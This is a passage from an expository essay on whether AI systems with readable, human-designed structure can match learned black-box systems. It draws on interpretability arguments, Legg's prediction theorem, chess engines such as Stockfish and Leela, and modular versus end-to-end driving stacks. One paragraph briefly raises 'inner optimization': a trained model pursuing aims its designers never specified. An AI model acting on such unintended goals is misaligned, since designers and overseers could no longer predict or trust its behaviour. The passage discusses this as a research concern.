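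Another commenter argued that structure helps with safety even when the contents are unreadable. A large diagram like the sprinkler one produces its answers through an inference algorithm that people wrote, which leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect. If researchers found that a neural network was running such an algorithm on a huge diagram, they would call it a breakthrough, even if they couldn't read the diagram. They already know that a system built directly on the diagram works this way. A reply partly accepted the argument, but noted that the diagram without the inference algorithm has basically the same structure as a neural network.

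A further comment argued that opacity comes from learning. People could read a neural network if a designer chose a meaning for every neuron and set the parameters to match, but a causal diagram with a billion nodes that an algorithm had found in data would be a black box. This seems the best explanation of the sprinkler example, where people can read what a person put in. The task also matters indirectly, because broad tasks need more knowledge than anyone can write down, so engineers have to use learning and lose the labels a designer would have chosen.

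### Simple learners with opaque contents

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubts some people's hope that a short, clear learning algorithm would make an AI safe. He describes the essay as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible but will come to look like noise as it learns and modifies itself. Transformers are already a bit like this, since the code that trains them is not very complicated but the trained models are.

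One of Wyeth's reasons comes from data compression. A program can shorten any file that contains a pattern, so a file that no program can shorten further has no pattern left and looks random. Insofar as understanding something means compressing it, Wyeth suggests, a mind full of deep knowledge would look like noise from the outside. But people can read a compressed file if they have the decoder, as when a zip file that looks like noise opens as ordinary text. Designers could also have a system store its knowledge in a less compressed form, which would take more memory.

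Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems every program has a much faster one, so none is the fastest. According to a commenter, the faster programs in the proof get their speed from tables of answers that no general method could compute. The theorem is a reason to doubt that a perfect algorithm for intelligence exists, but it has little to do with whether people could read a good one.

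People can know exactly what a training process rewards and still not know what the trained system will do, which matters for safety. During pretraining, a language model's loss for each next token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Yet the trained model may pursue aims its designers never specified, a problem Wyeth calls "inner optimization". He suspects that even the simplest learning algorithms would have this problem. He still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer designs, partly because people could choose more wisely what a system optimises.

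### What Legg's theorem implies

The most rigorous support for Wyeth's argument is a theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and a predictor's K is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

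Every predictor fails on some sequence. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the last bit it saw. A program that runs this predictor and prints the opposite of each guess produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor gets every bit wrong, even though the sequence is extremely simple. The same method works against any predictor p, and the program that defeats it consists of p and a few extra instructions, which add only c bits.

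Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence that defeats p can't be one of them, so its complexity is greater than n:

n < K(defeating sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

The predictor must therefore be longer than n − c bits. Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. Wyeth applies the theorem to the trained language model, because people rely on it to learn new patterns from the text they give it. A model that could do this for every pattern up to a high complexity would have to be complex itself.

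The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and connects it with the basic machine learning lesson that every learner needs assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, which has the best claim to being universal.

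But no practical task requires a system to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A program that always predicts 0 is tiny, yet it learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. Human text is only one source of patterns, and the theorem doesn't give a minimum size for a model of it. No one can work out that minimum from a model's file size either, because program length depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg notes that changing the language can alter the complexity of a single given sequence by any amount.

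The sequences that require long predictors also take an extraordinary amount of computation to produce. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program can, from some point on, produce the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n bits, it runs all programs up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and copies the first one that matches the sequence so far. For the hundredth bit the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which covers anything a real computer is likely to produce, but the predictor would then need up to about 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess. So a short program could in principle learn every pattern that matters in practice, but far too slowly to be useful. Legg adds that a version of his theorem holds for computing time, so a predictor with a time limit will fail on some sequences that take barely longer to compute.

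Neither version measures how readable a program is. Anyone can read a telephone directory despite its length, but mathematicians still can't explain the behaviour of the one-line Collatz rule after decades of trying.

Legg also showed that in any given formal system of mathematics, once n passes a limit of around 1,000, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n, even if it does. This result concerns a predictor's power to learn, so people who want to build only systems they can prove things about could still prove that the same program always halts, or that it never makes a payment without an approver.

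### A billion concepts in a known format

The case for readable parts includes the hope that a learning algorithm might store a billion concepts in a known format that a program could check. If designers also wrote the procedure that combines the concepts, a person could look up the entries behind a particular decision. Sutton and 1a3orn give reasons to think the contents must be vast, and Legg's theorem concerns length, so none of these arguments rules this out.

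One of Wentworth's commenters, who works on probabilistic programming, cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz as systems that are already large and legible. They may be too complex for any one person to understand in full, but people can read their parts. However, these systems were written by people, and the learned example in the discussion was much smaller. It was a model of handwritten characters that searched only among structures its designers had made readable. Another commenter doubted that the approach would still work for something a billion times more complicated, and asked how anyone would label in English the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

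The sprinkler problem also remains. A known format shows what kind of thing an entry is and how the system uses it, but not what the entry refers to. If the entry for tires were called "concept 48,201,977", people would have to work out its meaning by experiment. But they would only have to do this for the entries they needed, and they would know in advance how each one could affect the rest of the system.

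The commenter on probabilistic programming thought that readable formats might reduce performance in tasks such as recognising low-level visual patterns, but not in learning how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together. Sutton's history suggests that performance would fall in a wider range of tasks, because a readable format builds in human knowledge. But convolution also builds in human knowledge, and it helped. The outcome probably depends on whether designers can find a format that excludes few of the good solutions. If a learner with such a format matched a transformer's perplexity on the same text, and people could read its entries without years of new research, 1a3orn's prediction would be wrong.

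## Playing strength of handcrafted, hybrid and fully learned chess engines

Chess programmers have spent decades adding human knowledge to their engines and removing some of it. They test most changes over thousands of games, so their records show how much Elo engines gained or lost from particular kinds of human-designed structure.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. People had written both its search and its evaluation, and Stockfish's developers later took the same approach on ordinary computers. In 2017 AlphaZero played a match against Stockfish, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

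*Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) calls AlphaZero overwhelmingly superior, but its match against Stockfish compared whole systems that differed in search and hardware as well as evaluation. Stockfish also kept improving while it still used a handcrafted evaluation. According to its developers, version 11, the last release before they added a neural network, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero.

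Handcrafted Stockfish also did well against Leela Chess Zero, the public reproduction of AlphaZero. The chess news site Chessdom lists the results of their 100-game finals in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish won the Season 14 final, which ended in early 2019, by ten wins to nine, and the Season 18 final in mid-2020 by 23 wins to 16. A handcrafted evaluation with a very fast search could therefore compete with a large network and a slower search. Measuring how much the handcrafted evaluation itself limited Stockfish's strength required replacing it and leaving the rest of the engine unchanged.

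### How NNUE works

Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the programmer Hisayori Noda put it into Stockfish the following year as a proof of concept. Alpha-beta search scores millions of positions a second, so a large network would be too slow. NNUE saves time by reusing calculations between neighboring positions in the search, which differ by only one move.

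In the simplest version that Lombardo describes, the network has one input for every combination of square, piece type and color, or 64 × 6 × 2 = 768 inputs. An input is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. Each input has its own column of learned numbers, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1. The example below uses four pieces and columns of three made-up numbers.

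| Input equal to 1 | Its column |
|---|---|
| White king on g1 | (2, 0, 1) |
| White knight on f3 | (1, 3, −2) |
| Black king on g8 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Black pawn on e5 | (0, −2, 4) |
| Sum of the columns | (2, 2, 3) |

Suppose White moves the knight from f3 to g5, and the column for a white knight on g5 is (4, −1, 1). The other three pieces haven't moved, so the engine subtracts the knight's old column and adds its new one:

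(2, 2, 3) − (1, 3, −2) + (4, −1, 1) = (5, −2, 6)

Adding up all four columns again would give the same result. If the knight captured the pawn on e5 instead, the engine would also subtract the pawn's column.

The network then raises negative sums to zero and caps very large ones, which leaves (5, 0, 6), and passes the result to its later layers. If there were only one later layer, with weights 2, 1 and 3, the score would be 10 + 0 + 18 = 28, compared with 15 before the move. Because the network cuts off negative sums, the knight has no fixed value on g5. With different pieces on the board, the second sum might have stayed above zero, and the same move would have changed the score by a different amount.

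The saving is much larger in a full-size network. *Stockfish NNUE*, a reference page for chess programmers, describes the network that Stockfish adopted in 2020. The network kept 256 sums for each side, and each input combined a piece's square with the square of that side's king. A game starts with 30 pieces besides the kings, so computing one side's sums from scratch means adding 30 columns, while a quiet move only requires subtracting one column and adding another. A king move changes every input for that side, so the engine has to rebuild that side's sums.

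The first layer had about 10.5 million weights and the later layers about 17,000 in total, so the shortcut covered more than 99 percent of the network's weights. The engine also rounds the weights to small whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can handle many at a time. People designed the structure of an NNUE network to suit a handwritten search, and training sets its weights.

### Replacing the handcrafted evaluation

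In August 2020 the Stockfish developers compared the handcrafted and neural network evaluations inside the same engine. The engine was about 93 Elo stronger with the network in 60,000 fast games and 89 Elo stronger in 40,000 slower games on more processor threads, even though it searched only about half as many positions per second.

This is much better evidence than the AlphaZero match, because both versions used the same alpha-beta search. If anything, the comparison favored the handcrafted evaluation, since the developers had spent more than a decade tuning the engine around it.

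The network still depended on human chess knowledge. It learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching, and Ruoss and colleagues note that this version of Stockfish used human chess heuristics. Because the scores came from looking several moves ahead, the network learned to estimate immediately what the handcrafted evaluation could find only by searching. This is why it could beat the handcrafted evaluation when that was used without search.

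A patch from the same month made Stockfish use the network for balanced positions and the faster handcrafted evaluation for lopsided ones. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this gained about 20 Elo.

By 2023, the handcrafted evaluation added little to Stockfish's playing strength. *Remove classical evaluation* (Next Chess Move) includes a developers' note saying that it made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code but was used only when one side was so far ahead in material that the result was nearly decided. The developers removed it, and in three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo, with a margin of error of about one point. In the first test, the new version scored 49.7 percent against the old one.

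These tests measured only the handcrafted evaluation's last minor use. When used as the full evaluation, it is about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. A 250-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81 percent.

The gap had therefore grown from about 90 Elo to about 250, but the developers had frozen the handcrafted evaluation in 2020 and kept improving the network, so the growth isn't evidence that human knowledge was becoming less useful. The earlier figure of about 90 Elo is fairer to the handcrafted evaluation because it compares an evaluation tuned over many years with a new network. Even by that measure, the engine played substantially worse with the evaluation people could read.

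The next release, Stockfish 16.1, began using a second, smaller network to score easily decided positions quickly. Stockfish 19 dropped that network too, and its developers report that the engine became stronger in positions where the small network had performed poorly.

### Inputs that people still design

The developers hoped the old evaluation would give them ideas for new network inputs, but according to the 2023 note, this "did not materialize". Two years later, programmers found useful inputs of their own.

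The developers added *threat inputs*, each of which represents a piece on a particular square attacking another piece on a particular square (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). For example, one input is 1 when a white bishop on b5 attacks a black knight on c6. The developers kept the older piece-and-square inputs and estimated that the addition gained about 14 Elo on one type of processor. The work took more than half a year, and the discussion ran to over 11,000 messages.

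A network could in principle work out the threats from the piece positions, but NNUE has only a few narrow layers after its first one, and it has to be fast. The program already has code for how each piece moves, so it can compute the threats and give them to the network directly.

Stockfish's programmers also found that some of the network's inputs were unnecessary. In February 2026 they removed the inputs for attacks on kings, which made the network 13 megabytes smaller without any loss of strength in their tests, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) reports. Stockfish 19 removed more redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The programmers choose only what the network receives and leave the values to training, whereas Shannon had to decide for himself what a doubled pawn was worth.

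People still write and improve the search by hand. In Stockfish 18, they refined a method that adjusts the network's scores when the search has found similar positions to be better or worse than the network estimated. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. Each release combined changes to the inputs, the search and the training, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

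### Stockfish against Leela and Reckless

Stockfish played Leela again in the TCEC Season 28 final, which ended in September 2025. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* gives the score as 57.5 to 42.5, a lead of roughly 50 Elo. The organizers choose slightly uneven openings to limit draws, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41 and won its twelfth title in a row.

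The matches against Leela show that an engine with more human structure can still be the strongest. They compare a small network that scores many positions with a large network that scores far fewer. People also wrote Leela's Monte Carlo search, so the matches don't compare handwritten search with no search.

Stockfish's network runs on ordinary processors, while Leela's needs graphics processors, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of one equals a given amount of the other. Stockfish's networks also train on scores from Leela, so Stockfish's wins partly depend on what Leela's network learned.

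The gap between Leela and Stockfish is also not very stable. Leela lost the Season 24 and 25 finals by only 52 to 48. A post in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) says that Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the Season 29 league stage, although another post notes that the league has few games.

### Chessformer

Leela has also become stronger through a design that fits chess more closely. In *Chessformer*, a transformer described by Monroe and colleagues, each square's token initially encodes the piece on that square now and in the seven previous positions. The network chooses a move by scoring pairs of starting and destination squares.

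Attention by itself ignores the positions of tokens, so designers have to add them. Distance is usually a good guide to which words in a text are related, but a poor guide to which squares on a chessboard are. A bishop on a1 attacks h8 if the diagonal is clear, even though no two squares are farther apart. The connections between squares also change during a game, because a knight's jump from a square matters only if there is a knight on it, and pawns can block long lines.

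Monroe and colleagues therefore add a *geometric attention bias*. In each layer, the network compresses the whole position into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix a set of learned templates. The result is a table with a number for every pair of squares. The network adds this number to the usual attention score, which depends on the tokens' contents:

attention from square i to square j ∝ e^(content score + geometric bias)

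The authors give the example of a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5. The content scores pick out important pieces, and the geometric bias picks out squares a rook's move away. With made-up numbers for three of the squares, the calculation might look like this:

| Square | Content score | Geometric bias | Total | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5, with the pinned knight | 2 | 2 | 4 | 84% |
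| c3, empty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11% |
| e6, with another important piece | 2 | −1 | 1 | 4% |

The network learns its templates in training, so nobody programs the rook's movement into the table. The network can also change how it mixes the templates as the game develops. In one part of a Leela network, the bias covered many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks on the same data with different ways of representing where squares are on the board. The baseline learned a separate label for each square. A network that used the distance between squares, counted in files and ranks, was 40 Elo stronger, and one with the geometric bias was 83 Elo stronger. The geometric network was about 9 percent larger than the baseline, but a smaller version roughly matched the baseline with about 60 percent of the computation.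 This is the clearest case in chess of human-designed structure improving a learned system, because little else changed.

They also put a 191-million-parameter Chessformer into the full Leela engine and played it against a version with a convolutional network of about the same size. In 2,000 games at each of three time controls, the Chessformer version was 112, 111 and 105 Elo stronger. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela's gain can't all be attributed to the geometric bias, because the two networks differed in their whole architecture. The games were also short, with about 8 to 32 seconds per side plus a small increment.

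Convolution, Brooks's example of human structure, treats nearby squares as closely connected. That suits photographs better than chess, where a bishop can attack distant squares. So the gain came from replacing this human assumption with a looser one that fits chess better.

Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won three TCEC events in which Stockfish also played. They beat Stockfish in the final of the 32-engine Cup 11 and won Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which had about 40 entrants each. According to Chessdom's lists, Stockfish won the next five cups and Swiss 8 and 9, with Leela as runner-up every time.

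The design also makes the network easier to study. If the token for c1 attends strongly to the token for c5, a researcher knows which squares are involved. In an earlier network, Maia-2, each token covered the whole board, so researchers couldn't trace its attention to particular squares.

Monroe and colleagues also found that the two parts of the attention score had specialized on their own. For a given square, the geometric bias stayed similar from one position to the next, with an average correlation of 0.77, but it had almost nothing in common with the bias for other squares. The content scores changed much more between positions and were similar for all squares within a position. This helps researchers see where information comes from, though they still have to work out what the network does with it. Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but it shows that a more interpretable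 design doesn't have to be weaker.

### Playing strength without search

Comparing the same network with and without a search tree shows how much the handwritten search adds. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and an older, convolutional Leela network, and all the ratings below come from it.

| Network | Most probable move | Best score one move ahead | Search with 400 simulations |
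|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

A search of only 400 simulations added 478 Elo to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela compared with looking one move ahead, and 693 and 566 compared with playing the most probable move. These gains are several times larger than the roughly 90 Elo that Stockfish first gained from NNUE, though the Stockfish figure comes from a different rating pool.

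The large transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament. Monroe and colleagues anchored the ratings of a later tournament to that figure. In the later tournament, their Chessformer reached 2374 by playing its most probable move, using less than a fiftieth of the older transformer's computation, and 2466 by looking one move ahead. A network designed to suit the chessboard can therefore make up for some of the missing search.

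But these networks learned to play from systems that search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on about 15 billion scores from Stockfish 16. Stockfish was rated 2711, about 400 points above the network, when given the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had used to produce the scores. Leela's networks likewise learn from the moves that Monte Carlo search favors.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly for playing without one, because the moves a search prefers aren't always best for a player that can't look ahead, and because a weaker player reaches different positions. They took Leela's released Chessformer and trained it further on games it played against itself without searching. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed the same or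 rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo in play. High puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence that a network no longer needs search.

### Why one network was rated both 2895 and 2299

Ruoss and colleagues' transformer earned Lichess ratings of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots, in separate pools of players. If few games connect two pools, the same rating can represent different playing strengths in each.

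Taken literally, the two ratings mean that the network is evenly matched with a person rated 2895 and with a bot rated 2299, yet the person should score about 97 percent against the bot. The network's games give no evidence for that score, because the person and the bot haven't played each other.

Style of play may also matter. People often resign lost positions, while a bot may play on and benefit if the network fails to convert its advantage into a win. The network also received only the current position as input, so it needed a workaround to avoid draws by repetition. People playing blitz may miss small tactical errors that a program using search would punish.

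Ruoss and colleagues describe 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The rating of 2299 is more useful for comparing engine designs.

### Which human structure kept its value

Human-designed structure did make engines weaker when people wrote the rules for scoring positions. They could name factors such as king safety and pawn structure, but a sum of such terms missed too much of how pieces work together. Training a network to score positions worked better, but people could no longer see named reasons behind each score.

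Structure designed by humans remained useful where it gave the program exact facts about chess or a good way to use computation. A search can use the rules to work out exactly what follows from each move, and so correct a network's mistaken initial assessment. Threat inputs and Chessformer's geometry help a network detect relations on the board without fixing how important they are. This partly fits Sutton's argument, which recommends search and learning. But he also expects built-in knowledge of a field to hold programs back eventually, and in 2026 programmers are still making engines stronger with chess-specific knowledge.

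Some of that knowledge might become unnecessary if engines could use larger networks. Stockfish needs a very small network because it scores so many positions, and a larger one could have more capacity to compute threats itself. Search looks harder to replace, at least judging by the networks that play without it.

Chess is also unusually well suited to handwritten search, because its rules determine exactly what position each move produces. A program can try a move, examine the result and take the move back. Engineers who build a driving system have no such rules for what a pedestrian will do next.

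## Separate modules against single networks in driving and language

Engineers have usually split the job of driving among modules. *Perception* turns sensor data into objects and lanes, *prediction* estimates where other road users will go, and *planning* chooses the car's path. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), most driving software still has this form, though the modules increasingly use learning.

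### What gets lost between modules

An interface passes on only what its designers thought to include. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads on which a perception module could report nearly the same free space ahead. One is a highway with a traffic jam in the right lane. The other runs between a school and a waiting school bus as the children are coming out. A planner that receives only the free space lacks the information it needs to slow down on the second road. Engineers could add a field for schools, but they would also need one for every other circumstance that matters. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the more ordinary example of an object detector that passes on only a box and a label such as "car".

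Errors also accumulate across modules. If five modules are each right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right together about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). Real systems differ from this estimate because some errors are harmless, as when the planner doesn't need the information, and because conditions such as fog can make several modules fail at once, which makes failures less frequent but more serious.

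Engineers also train each module on a proxy for good driving. They might score a perception module on how accurately it locates every object in view. The module could then raise its score more by locating a hundred parked cars slightly more precisely than by detecting one child between them.

### How the final error reaches the first module

End-to-end training replaces these separate goals with one. It uses the chain rule from calculus to calculate how an early parameter affects the final error, by multiplying together the effects of each step on the next.

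Suppose a perception module with one parameter, a, turns a sensor reading x into a distance h = a·x. A planner with one parameter, b, turns that distance into a speed y = b·h. A human driver chose the speed t, and the loss is L = (y − t)². The chain rule gives

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂a = 2(y − t) · b · x

With x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the module outputs 6 meters and the planner sets a speed of 3 meters per second. If the human drove at 4 meters per second, the loss is 1 and the derivative is 2 · (−1) · 0.5 · 2 = −2. Raising a by 0.01 would therefore lower the loss by about 0.02, so an error in the speed changes the perception module. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, made this point in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, writing that the gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

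The interface has to let this signal through. If the perception module reported only "near" or "far", a tiny change in *a* would usually leave the word unchanged, so the derivative would be zero and the module would learn nothing from the speed. Jointly trained modules therefore usually exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training.

The same example shows how a readable output can lose its meaning. Suppose the true distance was 6 meters, so only the planner was wrong. Training still adjusts both parameters. If it moves each by 0.01 times its derivative, a becomes 3.02 and the module outputs 6.04 meters. The loss doesn't measure the error in h, so training can move h away from the true distance. Designers can prevent this drift by adding a second term to the loss that penalizes wrong distances, but training then has to balance two goals.

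### Three driving designs

| Design | What the planner receives | What engineers train it on | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stack | Objects, lanes and predicted paths | Each module's own task | Every message between modules |
| Single network | Embeddings | Driving | Sensor data and controls |
| Jointly trained stack | Embeddings, sometimes with readable outputs | Driving and intermediate tasks | The intermediate outputs |

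Driving with a single neural network is an old idea. Kapse describes ALVINN, a network with just 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle along real roads in 1989. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder.

*Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UniAD, a stack whose modules are trained jointly to reduce accumulated errors and poor coordination between them. UniAD performs five tasks that support planning, including detecting objects, mapping the road and predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and engineers can inspect the output of each. But joint training can weaken a module at its own task, as the distance example suggests. *DualAD* (2024) reports that perception became slightly less accurate when its researchers also trained for prediction and planning, as had already happened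 with UniAD.

Where a system produces readable outputs matters as much as whether it produces them. *PARA-Drive* (2024) found that modules could reach state-of-the-art performance in sequence, in parallel or in a mix of the two. In the parallel layout, the planner and the object detector both take the same grid of embeddings as input, a top-down representation of the area around the car. If the detector marks a cyclist and the car drives toward her anyway, an engineer learns that the grid contained the cyclist. The detector's output doesn't show what the planner did with that information, because the planner never received the detector's output.

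### What driving tests have measured

Researchers test these systems in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the system proposes a path for a recorded drive, but its proposal doesn't change the recording. In a *closed-loop* test, the system controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next.

Open-loop results can appear to favor removing modules, but they are a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports an open-loop collision rate of 0.43 percent over three seconds, compared with 0.71 percent for UniAD. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several planners, and the one with the highest score on one open-loop measure failed completely in half of 433 closed-loop scenes. It failed partly because the data were unfamiliar, as it had never trained in the simulator.

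Closed-loop tests also suggest that more information does not always help the planner. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) varied only the link between perception and planning. The perception network produced a 100-by-100 grid of embeddings. The researchers hid the outer columns from the planner and then merged neighboring squares into patches.

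| Squares or patches the planner could use | Successful test routes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 1,500 | 48% |
| 375 | 57% |
| 240 | 41% |

With the full grid, the planner often paid attention to distant or hidden places that were irrelevant to the situation. Holtz and colleagues think it had memorized landmarks from the training routes. A narrower link left less room for such accidental connections, but past some point it could no longer carry what the planner needed. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths only fell from 1.45 to 1.43 meters between the first and fourth rows, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement. People still can't read the information that crosses the narrower link, so the experiment is evidence for restricting interfaces but not for making them readable.

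Other results from the same benchmark suggest that readable intermediate tasks don't have to limit a system's performance. UniAD succeeded on 16 percent of the routes. A newer system, HiP-AD, succeeded on 69 percent with the same number of cameras, demonstrations from the same expert program and the same two kinds of human-readable labels, for objects and maps. The best system in the comparison, at 73 percent, used labels for objects only. It also learned from a handwritten driving program that receives the exact state of the simulated world. Handwritten planning is evidently good enough to train a network when perception is perfect, much as Stockfish's search was used to train networks to play chess.

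Gao and colleagues show what a single readable output can contribute. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose network estimates the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. A handwritten rule uses that estimate to limit the car's speed. When they removed the rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of the 433 scenes, and their system performed about as well as a competing network that has no such output. But they had trained their network to correct its steering and never to slow down, so the test doesn't show whether a network could have learned to brake as well as the rule does.

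### What Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye have chosen

All three companies sell the designs they defend. Tesla's is closest to the single network. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy accepts that modular systems are easier to debug but says their performance has a low ceiling. One of his examples is a large puddle, where a rule against driving through puddles conflicts with a rule against entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on how far the car can see. In a talk in February 2026, he described a car that backed away from geese standing in the road, and joked that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector" to work out whether a bird meant to cross.

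Elluswamy also acknowledges the problem that Holtz and colleagues found. By his rough estimate, thirty seconds of sensor data amount to two billion tokens, from which the network has to produce two numbers, for steering and acceleration. The network could easily learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. To address this, Tesla collects examples of rare situations from its customers' cars instead of narrowing the link. Its network can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights and explanations in words, which engineers use for debugging. But Elluswamy says some of these outputs can be detached when the car is driving, so they may not exist for a particular decision on the road.

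Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with two learned encoders. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data, and the other, a slower vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. These components exchange embeddings and are trained jointly, with the training signal passing through all of them. The system also outputs a readable description of objects and road elements, which a separate safety layer can use to check a path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the industry's early collections of specialized modules unmaintainable "spaghetti", but also rejects a pure end-to-end network as a black box.

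Waymo's and Tesla's designs are therefore more alike than their marketing suggests, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also argues. Both companies train their systems all the way from sensor input to driving decisions. The clearer difference is that Waymo's system relies on readable outputs as the car drives.

Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, made the case for separate subsystems in 2024. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, divide a system's error into two parts:

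total error = approximation error + generalization error

Approximation error grows when a design can't represent something important, such as the school bus, and generalization error grows when a system learns accidental patterns in its training data, such as the shaking branches. Fixed interfaces increase approximation error, but they reduce generalization error and the amount of data each part needs.

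To show how slow it can be to rely on data alone, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a system that fails once in a million hours and has to improve to once in ten million. Suppose its failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a chance of one in a billion per hour. A million cars that each drive an hour a day meet one failure a day, so the authors estimate about three years to find and fix 900 of them. This is too optimistic, because every fix makes the next failure rarer. The expected time is

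1000 × (1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days

or more than six years. Nobody knows how real failures are distributed, though, and a modular system has rare failures too.

The article also gives a reason to keep readable outputs even in a single network. A network trained only on steering and braking learns little from a tractor parked on the shoulder, because the tractor doesn't affect how the car is driven. If the network also has to detect every vehicle in view, it learns from that tractor and may recognize a tractor that later blocks the road. Readable outputs can therefore improve performance as well as help people debug the system.

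The companies' safety records can't show which design is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, where they operate and how much they have driven. The Chinese news service 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) reports that Tesla's new network has about 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as before. By Tesla's account, robotaxis running early versions had driven over 380,000 miles without supervision or a major accident. At 30 miles per hour, that is less than 13,000 hours, far too few to test for one failure in ten million hours. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles would take nearly 7 million hours.

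### From parsers to one transformer

Translation programs once had a similar chain of modules. A parser worked out the grammar of a sentence, a second module converted its words and structure, and a third produced the sentence in the new language. A parser that outputs a single analysis of "I saw the man with the telescope" has to decide who had the telescope. But the translation doesn't require that decision, because the French "J'ai vu l'homme avec le télescope" is ambiguous in the same way, and a wrong decision could mislead the later modules.

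Statistical systems then learned from translated texts, but they still had separate parts for matching phrases and for making the result fluent. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural network, and in 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, which they first tested on translation. Later language models learned to translate just by predicting text. Translation quality improved, but the systems became harder to interpret. An engineer could correct a mistranslated phrase in the old system by finding and changing its entry in the phrase table, but a transformer has no such entry.

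Researchers also tried to keep readable modules while training them together. A *neural module network* answers a question about an image by assembling small networks to suit the question. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", it might build

exists(and(find[red], above(find[circle])))

The modules pass each other heat maps of the image, so a person can see which region find[circle] selected. But if training rewards only the final answer, that module may learn to highlight something other than circles, much as the reported distance drifted in the driving example.

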